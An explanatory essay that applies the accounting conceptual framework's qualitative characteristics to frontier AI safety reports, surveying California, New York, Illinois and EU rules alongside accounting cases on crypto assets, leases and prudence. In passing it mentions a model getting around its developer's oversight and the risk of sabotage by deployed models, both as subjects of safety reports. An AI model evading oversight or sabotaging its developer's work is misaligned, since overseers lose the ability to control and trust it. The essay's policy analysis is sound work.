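# A conceptual framework of qualitative characteristics for AI safety reporting

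## What an accounting conceptual framework is, and what frontier AI safety reports are

In accounting, a conceptual framework is a document that states the purpose of financial reports, whom they serve and which qualities make their information useful. It contains no rules on specific items such as leases, pensions or inventory, but the people who write those rules consult it when deciding what to require.

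Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, publish reports on the dangers their models pose and how the companies address them. Several governments now require such reports, and Illinois will soon require outside audits as well. Lawmakers have said much less about what makes a safety report good, which is what a conceptual framework sets out for financial accounts.

### Standards, standard setters and the document beneath them

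A standard setter writes the detailed rules for financial reports. In the United States, this is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit organisation. More than a hundred other jurisdictions use the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. Each rule is called a standard. For example, one standard covers how an airline reports the aircraft it leases, and another covers when a software company counts a sale as revenue. The American standards are together called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP.

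The conceptual framework has less force than any of these. Where it differs from a standard, the company follows the standard, and an accountant can prepare a year's accounts without opening it. Its main readers are the boards and the people who argue with them, though accountants occasionally consult it about a transaction that no standard covers.

American accountants worked for decades without a conceptual framework. O'Reilly (2025) recounts the early history in *One Year Later*, an essay on what AI can learn from accounting. After the crash of 1929, the American Institute of Accountants, a private body, set out to bring order to company reporting, mostly by codifying practices businesses already used. Congress then passed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which required companies selling shares to the public to report their condition to a new regulator, the Securities and Exchange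 Commission (SEC). The reports had to be truthful and follow a standard format, but the laws left the details to the accountants.

Two part-time committees of the profession supplied those details until 1973. They took up problems as they arose and decided each on its own arguments, without an agreed purpose they could use to test their answers or make them consistent. In 1962, for example, Congress introduced an investment tax credit for companies that bought equipment, and the profession's board ruled that a company must spread the benefit over the equipment's working life. Several large audit firms objected, the SEC said it would accept either method, and in 1964 the board backed down and allowed both. Two identical companies could then buy the same machine and report different profits, and the board had no stated principle to defend its first ruling.

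The profession responded by asking what accounts were for. In 1973, a committee under Robert Trueblood, a senior partner in an accounting firm, reported that financial statements exist to provide information useful for economic decisions. Defenders of an accounting method then had to explain how it helped readers and could no longer rely on custom. The FASB, which also opened in 1973, built on this idea. Its 1980 Concepts Statement No. 2 arranged the qualities of useful information in a hierarchy with relevance and reliability at the top.

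In 2010 the FASB and the IASB issued joint chapters that replaced "reliability" with "faithful representation" and arranged the six characteristics as they are today. The American text, FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), incorporates later amendments. In 2018 the IASB revised its own version, which now includes prudence, meaning caution in judgements under uncertainty. The IASB added that prudence does not allow a company to understate its assets. AASB's *Qualitative characteristics of useful financial information*, from Australia's standard setter, reproduces the IASB's wording. The FASB and IASB versions no longer match word for word.

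### The six characteristics and the cost constraint

The boards call relevance and faithful representation fundamental, because information that lacks either is useless. They call comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability enhancing, because these make useful information more useful. These abstract definitions are easier to understand through the example of someone deciding whether to buy a used car based on the seller's written description.

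Information is relevant if it can make a difference to a reader's decision, as a used car's mileage can for a buyer. The FASB explains that information can do this by helping readers predict what will happen, by confirming or correcting what they thought before, or both. Materiality applies the same test to a particular item in a particular report. Leaving out a scratch on the bumper would not change a reasonable buyer's judgement, but leaving out a cracked engine block would. The FASB declines to set a general numerical threshold because, in its view, an item's size is seldom enough to determine whether it is material without considering its nature and circumstances.

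Faithful representation means that a depiction is complete, neutral and free from error. A car seller who lists the new tyres but omits the crash has not given a complete depiction. "Free from error" means that there are no errors in the description or in the process used to produce it, so an estimate can meet this standard and still turn out to be wrong. Suppose a mechanic estimates that the clutch will last another 20,000 miles and it fails after 12,000. The description was still faithful if the mechanic chose a suitable method and applied it properly, and if the seller called the figure an estimate and explained how the mechanic reached it and how far to trust it.

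Comparability lets readers see real similarities and differences. For example, fuel consumption figures help a buyer choose between two cars if both figures come from the same test. FASB distinguishes comparability from uniformity, because a format that makes unlike things look alike hides differences the reader needs to see. Reporting miles per gallon for both a petrol car and an electric car would hide such a difference.

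Verifiability means that independent and knowledgeable observers could agree that a depiction is faithful, though they need not agree on every detail. Two mechanics could check a car's mileage directly, by reading the odometer, or indirectly, by recalculating it from the service records.

Timeliness means that information is available early enough to influence a decision. An inspection report that arrives after the buyer has paid is too late to influence the purchase, however good the inspection.

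A report is understandable if it is clear and concise to a reader who has reasonable knowledge of the subject and studies it with care. For example, "the gearbox slips in third" is more useful to a car buyer than a page of diagnostic codes. But the seller must still describe a fault that is hard to explain, because leaving it out would make the description easier to read but misleading.

All six characteristics are subject to a cost constraint, which requires the benefit of reporting something to justify the cost of producing and using the information. Taking a car's engine apart would tell the buyer a good deal about wear, but nobody would pay for that on a cheap car. For company accounts, FASB notes that investors ultimately bear this cost through lower returns, even though the company does most of the work.

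### What AI developers publish

In AI, "framework" can also mean a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how it responds. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A conceptual framework for safety reports would underlie the reporting rules for all developers rather than being any one developer's policy.

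The company writes its safety framework in advance of any particular model and revises it from time to time. The contents were once entirely its own choice. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually SB 53 for short, now sets a list of ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address in late 2026. They include the following:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the protective measures that follow;
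- the review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to copy it;
- the response to serious incidents;
- the risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around the company's oversight.

The developer decides what goes under each heading. The statute tells it to describe its thresholds and leaves their level to the company.

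A system card accompanies a model at release. The developer's staff write it, sometimes with contributions from outside testers, and some companies call it a model card. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" and accepts a system card in its place. The report need only give a release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions, a website, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took under its safety framework. In practice, system cards contain much more than this and often exceed a hundred pages. They typically report benchmark scores, tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, checks on the safeguards, and examples of the model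 misbehaving.

Risk reports are newer and their form is less settled. In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose, using test results as evidence. The report often covers several models over a period of time, including models used only inside the company. Anthropic published an early example in October 2025, arguing that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low but not negligible. Readers can dispute such an argument more easily than a table of scores.

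The American state laws do not require a public document of this type. Their closest equivalent is a summary of the risks from internal use, which large developers send confidentially to a state agency every three months by default.

### Laws and codes that require the documents

The American laws share most of their wording. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the same core regulatory template. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

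New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets out in full, brought the text close to that of California's law. One difference that affects reporting is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its safety framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

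Illinois went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says this is the first American state AI law to require such an audit.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by groups chaired by outside experts, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory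 prepares a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a Safety and Security Model Report. The Model Report must include the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, so it has more in common with a risk report than with a system card. It goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | What a large developer must produce |
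|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public safety framework; public report with each new model; confidential summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same documents, and a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Most provisions take effect January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | The same documents as New York, and a published audit report with redactions |
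| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the Commission has enforced the AI Act duties behind it since August 2, 2026 | Safety framework and Model Report for the AI Office |

The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the authority to do so, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

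*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments and found that, despite their differences, all contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. According to the study, this is partly because many of the same researchers, companies and campaign groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic.

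Laws that agree on a developer's duties may not agree on how well it must perform them. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is an overstatement for Europe, where the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against the risks. It seems right for the three American states, where a developer can comply by setting a lax threshold, publishing it, and keeping to it. If such laws work, they do so by letting outsiders see what the company does and object to it, so their success depends heavily on the quality of the published reports.

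### Quality words without definitions

The California legislature wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that existing reports were not all "consistent and sufficient", and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" would give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". New York's legislature copied the passage but changed "reporting" to "disclosures". Neither law's definitions section explains any of these terms.

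"Objective" could mean free from bias, which accountants call neutrality, or it could mean that outsiders can check the result, which they call verifiability. An expert's careful guess at the chance of a disaster may be neutral without being verifiable. "Accurate" is also a problem. The FASB expressly says that faithful representation does not mean accuracy in every respect, because nobody can show that an estimate of something unobservable is right or wrong. Many of the important claims in a safety report are estimates of that kind.

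The word "standardized" fits poorly with the rest of the statute, under which each developer defines its own thresholds and runs its own tests. The statute's findings are also not legally binding. The enforceable sections require "summaries", and their closest equivalent to a quality rule is a ban on materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

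Illinois included no findings, but it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting. In finance, the phrase refers to a body of written standards. The Illinois definitions do not cover what it means for an AI company's safety framework, and ARI observes that an independent private market for checking such companies does not yet exist. Auditors have until 2028 to work out how to meet the requirement.

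*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It attributes this to the discretion that the EU rules leave to each provider.

### The nearest attempts at general principles

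The most direct attempt to apply the accounting model to AI came from the AI Disclosures Project, which the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly co-directs at the Social Science Research Council. When it began in 2024, the project aimed to build a disclosure and auditing system that could become the basis for "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". O'Reilly wanted AI companies to register, pool the measurements they already used to run their systems, and agree on how to report them. Under his proposal, auditors would eventually found a body to maintain the standards, but he thought it was too early to write them.

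A year later, in a foreword to the essay, the project conceded that "we didn't get very far initially", which it blamed on the difficulty of finding a standard language for such a young technology. It has since turned to the logs and monitoring data that companies keep internally, and to technical protocols that could carry disclosures automatically. Its experience is some evidence that common rules are hard to write at this stage, but weaker evidence about a conceptual framework, which it did not set out to write. "Generally accepted" principles on the GAAP model are standards, and American accounting had standards for about forty years before it had a document explaining their purpose.

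Other texts contain parts of the missing document. The European Commission's Code sets out named principles, including contextual risk assessment, but these cover how a developer should manage risk, not what qualities its reports should have. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, used the Code to draw up an outline safety framework, which requires model evaluations to meet scientific standards of "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". These are criteria for testing, and a developer could run an excellent test but report it late or report only the favourable results.

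In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues from the regulator's perspective that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions that providers partly wrote themselves and that are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim: what the company takes "safe" to mean, what it counts as a conclusive evaluation, and when it decides to stop testing. Providers could still choose as they like, provided they disclosed their choices. This resembles the accountants' treatment of estimates, though it covers only part of what the six characteristics do.

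None of the three state laws contains or refers to a conceptual framework for safety reports, and the proposals above do not go as far as creating one. A standards body or industry group may nonetheless have adopted one. The state laws could accommodate such a framework, since they already require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards. New York's RAISE Act also creates an office somewhat like a standard setter inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and provides for rulemaking. When the act takes effect in January 2027, the legislature's guidance on what makes a good disclosure will consist mostly of the phrase "timely and accurate."

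## How accounting boards use the characteristics to settle disputes

With each standard, an accounting board publishes a basis for conclusions, which sets out the alternatives it considered, the objections it received and the reasons for its decision. Readers can use these documents to check how much the characteristics affected the decision. They largely determine the outcome of some disputes, but in others both sides can cite them in support.

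### A search that starts from relevance

In paragraphs QC17 and QC18 of its framework, FASB gives a procedure for applying the two fundamental characteristics:

1. Find an economic phenomenon, meaning something real about the company such as a debt or a fall in sales, that could be useful to readers.
2. Identify the type of information about it that would be most relevant.
3. Check whether that information is available and whether the company can represent it faithfully. If so, stop. If not, repeat with the next most relevant type.

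Suppose a car buyer wants to know how long the engine will last. The most relevant information would be a forecast of the miles remaining. If no mechanic has a sound method of forecasting this, the seller reports the next most relevant information, perhaps the result of a compression test. If nobody has tested the engine, the seller reports its mileage.

Choosing what to report starts with what the reader needs, then turns to what the company can supply. A company that started with what it could supply might report something true but useless. In FASB's example, a company receives a building through a government grant and reports that the building cost nothing. This represents the cost faithfully but is of little use to an investor.

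The procedure grew out of a joint staff paper, the IASB/FASB's *Qualitative Characteristics 3* (2005). Until then, board members had handled conflicts between characteristics either by trading some of one quality for more of another or by ranking one quality above another. The staff reported that neither approach had helped much when the characteristics pointed to different answers. They proposed a flow chart with fourteen numbered stages and tried it on decisions the boards had already made.

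One of these cases concerned inventions that a company develops itself. An invention's fair value, roughly the price it would fetch, is relevant to investors. But nobody could verify it, so it failed the test of faithful representation, which in 2005 still included verifiability. The company could faithfully report what it had spent on research, but the staff judged this figure irrelevant because it neither helped investors make predictions nor confirmed earlier ones. Since neither figure met both requirements, the analysis ended with no asset on the balance sheet.

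Another decision concerned companies that owe their employees payments tied to the share price. The FASB had let private companies use a simpler figure than fair value, and the staff explained this as giving up a little relevance so that private companies could represent the information more faithfully. They also admitted that the FASB's stated reason at the time was different: to make the rule cheaper to apply. The example therefore shows that the decision is consistent with the procedure, but not that the FASB used the procedure to reach it.

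Sometimes the procedure gives no answer, and the staff conceded that it was "by no means an automatic answer machine". For example, a company can group its expenses by type, such as salaries and rent, or by function, such as manufacturing and marketing. Both groupings are relevant and can be faithful. The staff could only suggest judging which one most readers need, or reporting both.

### Why four characteristics rank below the other two

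The boards did not explicitly rank the characteristics in their 2006 discussion paper, and the replies showed that readers were confused about how the characteristics fitted together. The boards later divided them into two tiers. FASB defends the tiers on the grounds that the lower four characteristics cannot make irrelevant or unfaithful information useful, while relevant and faithful information can be useful without any of them. If ten car sellers all wind back their odometers, the buyer can quickly obtain and easily compare the ten readings, but all of them are misleading.

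Earlier frameworks disagreed on how to rank comparability. The international framework of 1989 ranked it equally with relevance and reliability, while the FASB's 1980 statement ranked it lower.

The ranking matters most when a board wants to change a rule. A new method usually makes this year's accounts harder to compare with last year's, and if comparability were fundamental, that could be enough to block it. FASB accepts a temporary loss of comparability if relevance or faithful representation improves in the longer term. According to the IASB, some people had opposed new methods because some readers might not understand them, even though the methods would produce useful information. If the board had made understandability fundamental, companies might have had grounds for leaving out very complicated information.

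Boards still use the lower four characteristics to settle some questions. If two ways of depicting something are equally relevant and faithful, a board can choose the one that is easier to compare, check or understand.

According to the IASB staff's *Comment Letter summary* (2008), most respondents to that year's exposure draft supported the two tiers. Those who disagreed called the division arbitrary or thought the most important quality depends on the case. Some feared companies would treat the lower four qualities as optional, and argued that every report should have all six to some degree.

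The asymmetry argument answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it deals less well with that last point. The boards define information as relevant if it can make a difference to decisions, so a report that arrives after every decision it could have informed is irrelevant by their own definition. The boards reply that late information can still confirm or correct what readers thought before. That is a good answer for annual accounts, since investors will decide again next year whether to hold the shares, but a weaker one when the decision can't be made again.

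### Crypto assets and the case for relevance

American companies used to account for crypto assets such as bitcoin as intangible assets with no fixed life, like many trademarks. They first recorded the assets at cost. According to KPMG, they then wrote an asset down whenever its fair value fell below the recorded amount, and could never reverse the write-down, even if the price recovered within the same reporting period.

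In 2023 the FASB changed its rule for certain crypto assets. Companies now report them at fair value on each reporting date and include every rise or fall in net income. The change applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2024, as EY's *FASB requires fair value accounting and enhanced disclosures for certain crypto assets* (2023) notes.

Suppose a company buys a crypto asset for 100. The price is 60 at the end of the first year and 150 at the end of the second, and the company sells at 150 early in the third. Leaving out taxes and fees, the two rules give these results:

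| | Market price | Old rule: balance sheet | Old rule: profit or loss | New rule: balance sheet | New rule: profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| End of year 1 | 60 | 60 | −40 | 60 | −40 |
| End of year 2 | 150 | 60 | 0 | 150 | +90 |
| Sale in year 3 | 150 | – | +90 | – | 0 |

The total profit is 50 under both rules. But under the old rule, an investor reading the accounts at the end of year 2 saw an asset listed at 60 that the company could sell for 150. The gain of 90 appeared only when managers chose to sell.

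The company had calculated the 60 correctly, an auditor could check it, and it was cautious, but it did not help investors much. FASB argued from relevance that companies realise value from crypto assets mainly by exchanging them, so investors need to know the price at which the company could sell and how that price has moved. Fair value also passed the check on faithful representation fairly easily, because companies already had to work it out to test for write-downs.

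The board also rejected, on grounds of relevance, a compromise that would have had companies test for write-downs only at the end of each reporting period. Companies would no longer have had to write an asset down for a dip in the middle of a quarter, but they still could not have reported a rise above the recorded amount. The board rejected a separate proposal to let companies keep the old method mainly on grounds of comparability, because two similar companies with the same holdings could have reported different figures.

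A few respondents wanted to keep price changes out of net income until the company sold the asset, because they worried that earnings would swing. FASB answered that many investors wanted to see those swings, and that reporting both rises and falls was neutral.

Some respondents asked the FASB to rule out fair value for tokens that hardly trade, warning that their prices could be unreliable, or even fake, because traders can stage sales to manipulate them. The FASB refused, partly because its general rules on fair value already covered assets without an active market, and partly because respondents could not agree on what an inactive market was. It accepted that the fair value of such a token might be close to zero. It did exclude non-fungible tokens, which are one of a kind, because their prices could be expensive to obtain and might not be relevant to investors.

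This was an easy test of the characteristics, because nearly 500 respondents to an earlier consultation had asked the FASB to take up crypto assets, and nearly all of the 83 comment letters on its proposal supported fair value. The framework's statement of purpose may have mattered more when the FASB considered one argument for the change. Some supporters said the old rule was a barrier to the acceptance of crypto assets. The FASB gave this argument no weight, because its job was to inform investors.

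### Leases and the cost of completeness

Lease accounting was much more contentious. Under the old rules, a company that rented equipment or property recorded finance leases on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt, but kept operating leases off it. An airline that borrowed to buy an aircraft therefore showed a debt, while a competitor with an operating lease on an identical aircraft showed only the annual rent.

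The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 16 Leases* (2022) reports that many investors estimated the missing debt themselves, for example by multiplying the annual rent by eight. By this method, an airline paying 10 million a year in rent would have 80 million added to its debts. Other investors could not make such adjustments and used the reported figures. Companies could also write contracts to put a lease in the class they preferred.

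IFRS 16, the IASB's lease standard, removed the distinction between operating and finance leases for companies that rent. They must now show an asset for the right to use the property and a liability for the payments they owe. The IASB justified this mainly by faithful representation, particularly completeness, because balance sheets had left out obligations that existed. Comparability was a second reason. Relevance was hardly in doubt, since many investors were already estimating the missing liabilities.

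Most of the resistance was about cost. The two boards, which worked on leases together, received 786 letters on their 2010 draft and 641 on a second draft in 2013. Respondents generally supported putting leases on the balance sheet, but almost all who commented on the first draft worried about the expense and complexity. That draft would have required companies to predict rents that depended on future sales, and to assume the longest lease term that was more likely than not. The boards simplified both requirements.

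The IASB also used the cost constraint to create two exemptions. The first covers leases of 12 months or less. Some respondents had suggested five years, but the IASB thought that even three-year leases were more likely to create material assets and debts, which the standard was meant to reveal.

The second exemption covers items that are cheap when new, such as laptops, telephones and small pieces of office furniture. The IASB had in mind a value of around US$5,000 or less. Its fieldwork found that in most cases these leases would be immaterial even when added together. Companies may leave out immaterial items anyway, but without the exemption a company would have to show that its cheap leases were immaterial in total. The IASB kept the exemption because doing so could be a lot of work, especially for a small company.

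The IASB also limited how companies could exploit the exemption. A company cannot treat a large computer system as a collection of cheap parts if the parts depend heavily on one another. It must also disclose what it spends on the leases it leaves off the balance sheet, so readers can see roughly how much is missing.

The IASB rejected a third possible exemption, for assets that are not "core" to the business, which might include a bank's delivery vans. It expected companies to interpret "core" differently, which would have made their accounts harder to compare.

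The two boards then disagreed about how the cost of a lease should appear in profit, although they had agreed on the characteristics and heard the same evidence. The IASB treats every lease on the balance sheet as a form of borrowing, with separate charges for interest and for the declining value of the asset. The FASB kept two classes of lease, and under its rules a company reports a single, level expense for many leases.

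Most investors whom the IASB consulted saw leases as similar to debt. But most of those who followed retailers, hotels and restaurants preferred a single expense for property, and some companies argued that a shop's rent is simply rent. Some respondents said that a single, level expense was the more faithful representation. The characteristics could not settle the dispute, because judging whether a depiction is faithful requires agreement on what it depicts, and the two sides disagreed about what a lease is.

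### How "reliability" became "faithful representation"

Boards also argue about the characteristics themselves. In its 1980 statement, the FASB defined "reliability" as a combination of representational faithfulness, verifiability and neutrality. In 2006 the FASB and the IASB proposed replacing the term with "faithful representation". They received 179 responses to their discussion paper and 142 to the 2008 exposure draft, and many respondents opposed the new name.

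The boards argued that people did not agree on what "reliability" meant. In comments on earlier standards, some had used it to mean that outsiders could check a figure, and others to mean that the figure contained no material error. A few seemed to think it meant precision. FASB concluded that its attempts to explain the word had failed.

Opponents replied that the boards should try harder to define reliability. IASB staff recorded that they also objected to the substance of the change, because whether readers can rely on an estimate depends partly on how uncertain it is. A company could describe a wild guess faithfully, but readers still couldn't rely on it.

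The boards took the objections as further evidence of confusion, because many people who defended reliability described what the boards called verifiability. This is a fair argument for a new name, but it does little to answer respondents who understood the proposal and wanted dependability to remain an essential quality. Some critics also suspected that the boards were trying to allow more use of fair values.

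It is hard to tell from the letters what investors thought. Of the first 139 replies to the exposure draft, only 12 came from investors, analysts and other users of accounts, compared with 32 from professional organisations. The staff gave every letter equal weight and did not count how many took each side.

The boards made a second change at the same time that probably matters more in practice. In the 2006 paper, verifiability was part of faithful representation, so information that nobody could verify would have failed a fundamental test. The joint staff had defended this view a year earlier, writing that there was no point in reporting something that "is merely an assertion".

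Respondents pointed out that this might exclude a lot. Accounts depend on estimates of future cash flows, how long a machine will last and what it will sell for afterwards, and nobody can verify such estimates directly. The boards agreed that accounts would be much less useful without them and moved verifiability to the lower tier, although many other respondents had wanted it to be a fundamental characteristic in its own right. Under the new arrangement, the staff's 2005 argument about inventions no longer works as written, since an estimate of an invention's value is not ruled out merely because outsiders cannot verify it.

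The IASB reopened the question when it revised its framework in 2018. Some respondents still wanted "reliability" back. Their best argument was that, under the 2010 text, a company could faithfully represent almost anything by adding enough explanation, so the characteristic no longer kept anything out of the accounts. The IASB found that its standards mostly used "reliable" to mean that a measurement was not too uncertain. It kept the name "faithful representation" and added a discussion of uncertainty.

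The IASB also published a side-by-side comparison and concluded that faithful representation in 2018 was substantially the same as reliability in 1989. In the first row, the 1989 text requires that users can depend on information to represent something faithfully. The 2018 text requires only that the information does so, and leaves out the words about users being able to depend on it, which the critics had asked for.

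### Prudence, dropped and restored

The 1989 international framework listed prudence as part of reliability. Many accountants considered this common sense, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own companies and a little deliberate caution would make the figures more accurate.

In 2010 the boards removed prudence from their framework because they thought it conflicted with neutrality. They argued that understating an asset in one year leads to overstated profit in a later one. Suppose a company's best estimate of an asset's value is 90, but it reports 70 to be safe. If it sells the asset for 90 the next year, it reports a profit of 20 that it did not earn that year. Managers could use this to make a poor year look better.

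Some respondents said that bias is not always bad, especially if it makes information more relevant to some readers. Others thought neutrality was impossible because information meant to influence decisions has a purpose. The boards replied that information can change what people do and still be neutral, as long as the company has not slanted it to push readers towards a particular choice.

After removing the word "prudence", the IASB found that people still used it, not always explaining what they meant, and that some now described accounts under its standards as imprudent. It identified two meanings. "Cautious prudence" applies the same care to good and bad news. "Asymmetric prudence" treats the two differently, for example by requiring stronger evidence for a gain than for a loss. The old American rule on crypto assets was an example of asymmetric prudence.

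The IASB restored only the first kind of prudence, which overlaps with neutrality because it forbids understatement as well as overstatement. The IASB argues that it is still needed because managers have a natural bias towards optimism and must take particular care to reach a neutral figure. On this view, prudence is a way of reaching neutrality and not a separate goal.

Supporters of asymmetric prudence argued that investors care more about losses than about gains, and that holding back reported profits would limit bonuses and payouts to shareholders. The IASB objected that a general rule requiring asymmetric prudence could stop companies from reporting gains that investors need to know about, and could allow a company to report less than its own unbiased estimate.

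The IASB's 2018 framework allows individual standards to treat good and bad news differently where this gives readers the most relevant and faithful information. For example, one existing standard sets different thresholds for recording a possible liability and a possible asset. The FASB made no matching changes that year, so the American framework still leaves out prudence.

### Trading relevance against uncertainty

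In 2005 the joint staff hoped that an orderly procedure would replace trade-offs between characteristics. The 2010 text therefore required both relevance and faithful representation, with no explicit trade-off between them. Respondents complained for years, mainly because they wanted to know how much uncertainty was tolerable in a figure that readers badly needed. The IASB restored the trade-off in 2018.

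In paragraphs 2.19 to 2.22 of the revised framework, the IASB begins with measurement uncertainty, which arises when a company cannot observe an amount directly and must estimate it. Even a highly uncertain estimate can be useful. But the most relevant estimate may be so uncertain that it is doubtful whether it represents the phenomenon faithfully enough. The IASB then allows three outcomes:

- The company reports the uncertain estimate, describes it, and explains the uncertainties that affect it.
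- If that would not be faithful enough, the company reports a different estimate that is slightly less relevant and less uncertain.
- In limited circumstances no estimate is useful, and the company gives information that does not rely on one.

If a company's factory pollutes a river, investors would most like to know the eventual cost of the clean-up. If engineers can say only that it will probably fall between 20 million and 200 million, the company might still report an estimate, with the range and the reasons it is so wide. If there is no sound basis even for that estimate, the company might report the cost of the work needed over the next two years, which is easier to estimate. If the engineers don't yet know what is in the water, the company may only be able to describe the spill and its response.

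AI safety reports have much the same problem, because the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe is both their most important figure and one of the hardest to estimate.

The boards disagree about whether uncertainty undermines relevance or faithful representation. FASB still writes that a sufficiently uncertain estimate is of questionable relevance. The IASB proposed something similar in 2015, but respondents persuaded it that uncertainty is a problem for faithful representation. A subject does not become less important to readers because it is difficult to measure, and a very uncertain figure may be the only relevant one available. Under the IASB's version, a company cannot use uncertainty to argue that readers do not need to know about a subject, and has to look for another way to inform them.

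If each fundamental characteristic has a minimum level, a company can accept less of one in return for more of the other, as long as both stay above their minimums, without breaking the rule that information lacking either is useless. The IASB's wording suggests such minimums, since the test is whether an estimate is "sufficiently" faithful. The IASB does not say where the minimum lies, and two careful accountants could choose different outcomes from the list for the polluted river.

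## Deciding whom the report serves and what it must include

The accounting boards FASB and the IASB judge whether information is useful by what readers need, so they must first decide who the readers are. They name investors, lenders and other creditors as the primary users of company accounts, partly because most of these people cannot make a company answer their questions and must rely on what it publishes. Regulators also read accounts, but the boards do not design accounts for them because regulators can demand the information they want.

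### Five groups of readers

A safety report could serve at least five groups, each with its own decisions to make:

| Reader | Decision | Facts the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, seek a penalty or change the rules | Size of the main risks; serious incidents; internal use; whether the company followed its safety framework |
| Business customer | Whether to build a product on the model, and what protection to add | Which attacks the safeguards stop and which they miss; how the developer tested them |
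| Another developer | Whether to change its own tests and safeguards | New dangerous capabilities; near misses; methods that failed |
| Investor | Whether to buy, hold or sell | Likely cost of accidents, lawsuits, fines and delayed releases |
| Person exposed to the risk | Whether to press for stricter rules or take precautions | How likely and how bad the harm is; what the company promised; who checked |

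These needs overlap, since everyone listed in the table would want to know that a major safeguard had failed. But an investor can ignore a danger that will never cost the company money, and another developer may want details of an attack that would mean nothing to most of the public.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that business customers need a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently provide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe. With one from the developer, a hospital that builds a triage tool on a frontier model could fit the developer's argument into its own safety case.

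People exposed to the risk are the hardest group to fit into the accounting model. Someone who loses power in an AI-assisted attack on the grid may never have used the company's AI or owned its shares, so she would have no contract to cancel or shares to sell. She can write to her representative, but if the report only has to support its readers' decisions, the company might owe her very little.

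### Decisions and accountability

Government accounting has a similar problem, because taxpayers who dislike how a city spends their money cannot sell their stake in it. IPSASB's *Conceptual Framework Update* (2023), from the board that writes international accounting standards for the public sector, gives reports two aims, to inform decisions and to support accountability. Information can be relevant to accountability because it helps readers judge whether managers used resources well, delivered what they had promised and obeyed the law.

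The two aims can require different facts. Suppose a developer promised that outside experts would test every model before release, skipped the test for one model, and has since withdrawn that model. Customers no longer have a decision to make about it, but anyone who wants to know whether the company keeps its promises would still want to hear about the missed test, even a year late.

The scope of accountability could also expand without limit, since almost any fact about a company bears on how well its managers behave. Accountability works best when readers can compare a company's conduct with definite commitments. Safety frameworks supply these, and the American state laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. The findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), list accountability among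 the benefits of transparency, along with competition and public trust. There is good reason for a framework for safety reports to adopt both aims.

A report can name its intended readers without anyone consulting them. *Making up users* (Young, 2006) traces how American accountants came to justify their rules by the needs of "users". Older textbooks listed the likely readers of accounts but did not use them to choose between accounting methods. In 1974, the FASB consulted on whether the purpose of accounts should be to inform economic decisions, and more than 60% of respondents were opposed. The Trueblood committee, which had proposed this purpose a year earlier, admitted that nobody had established precisely what role accounts play in such decisions.

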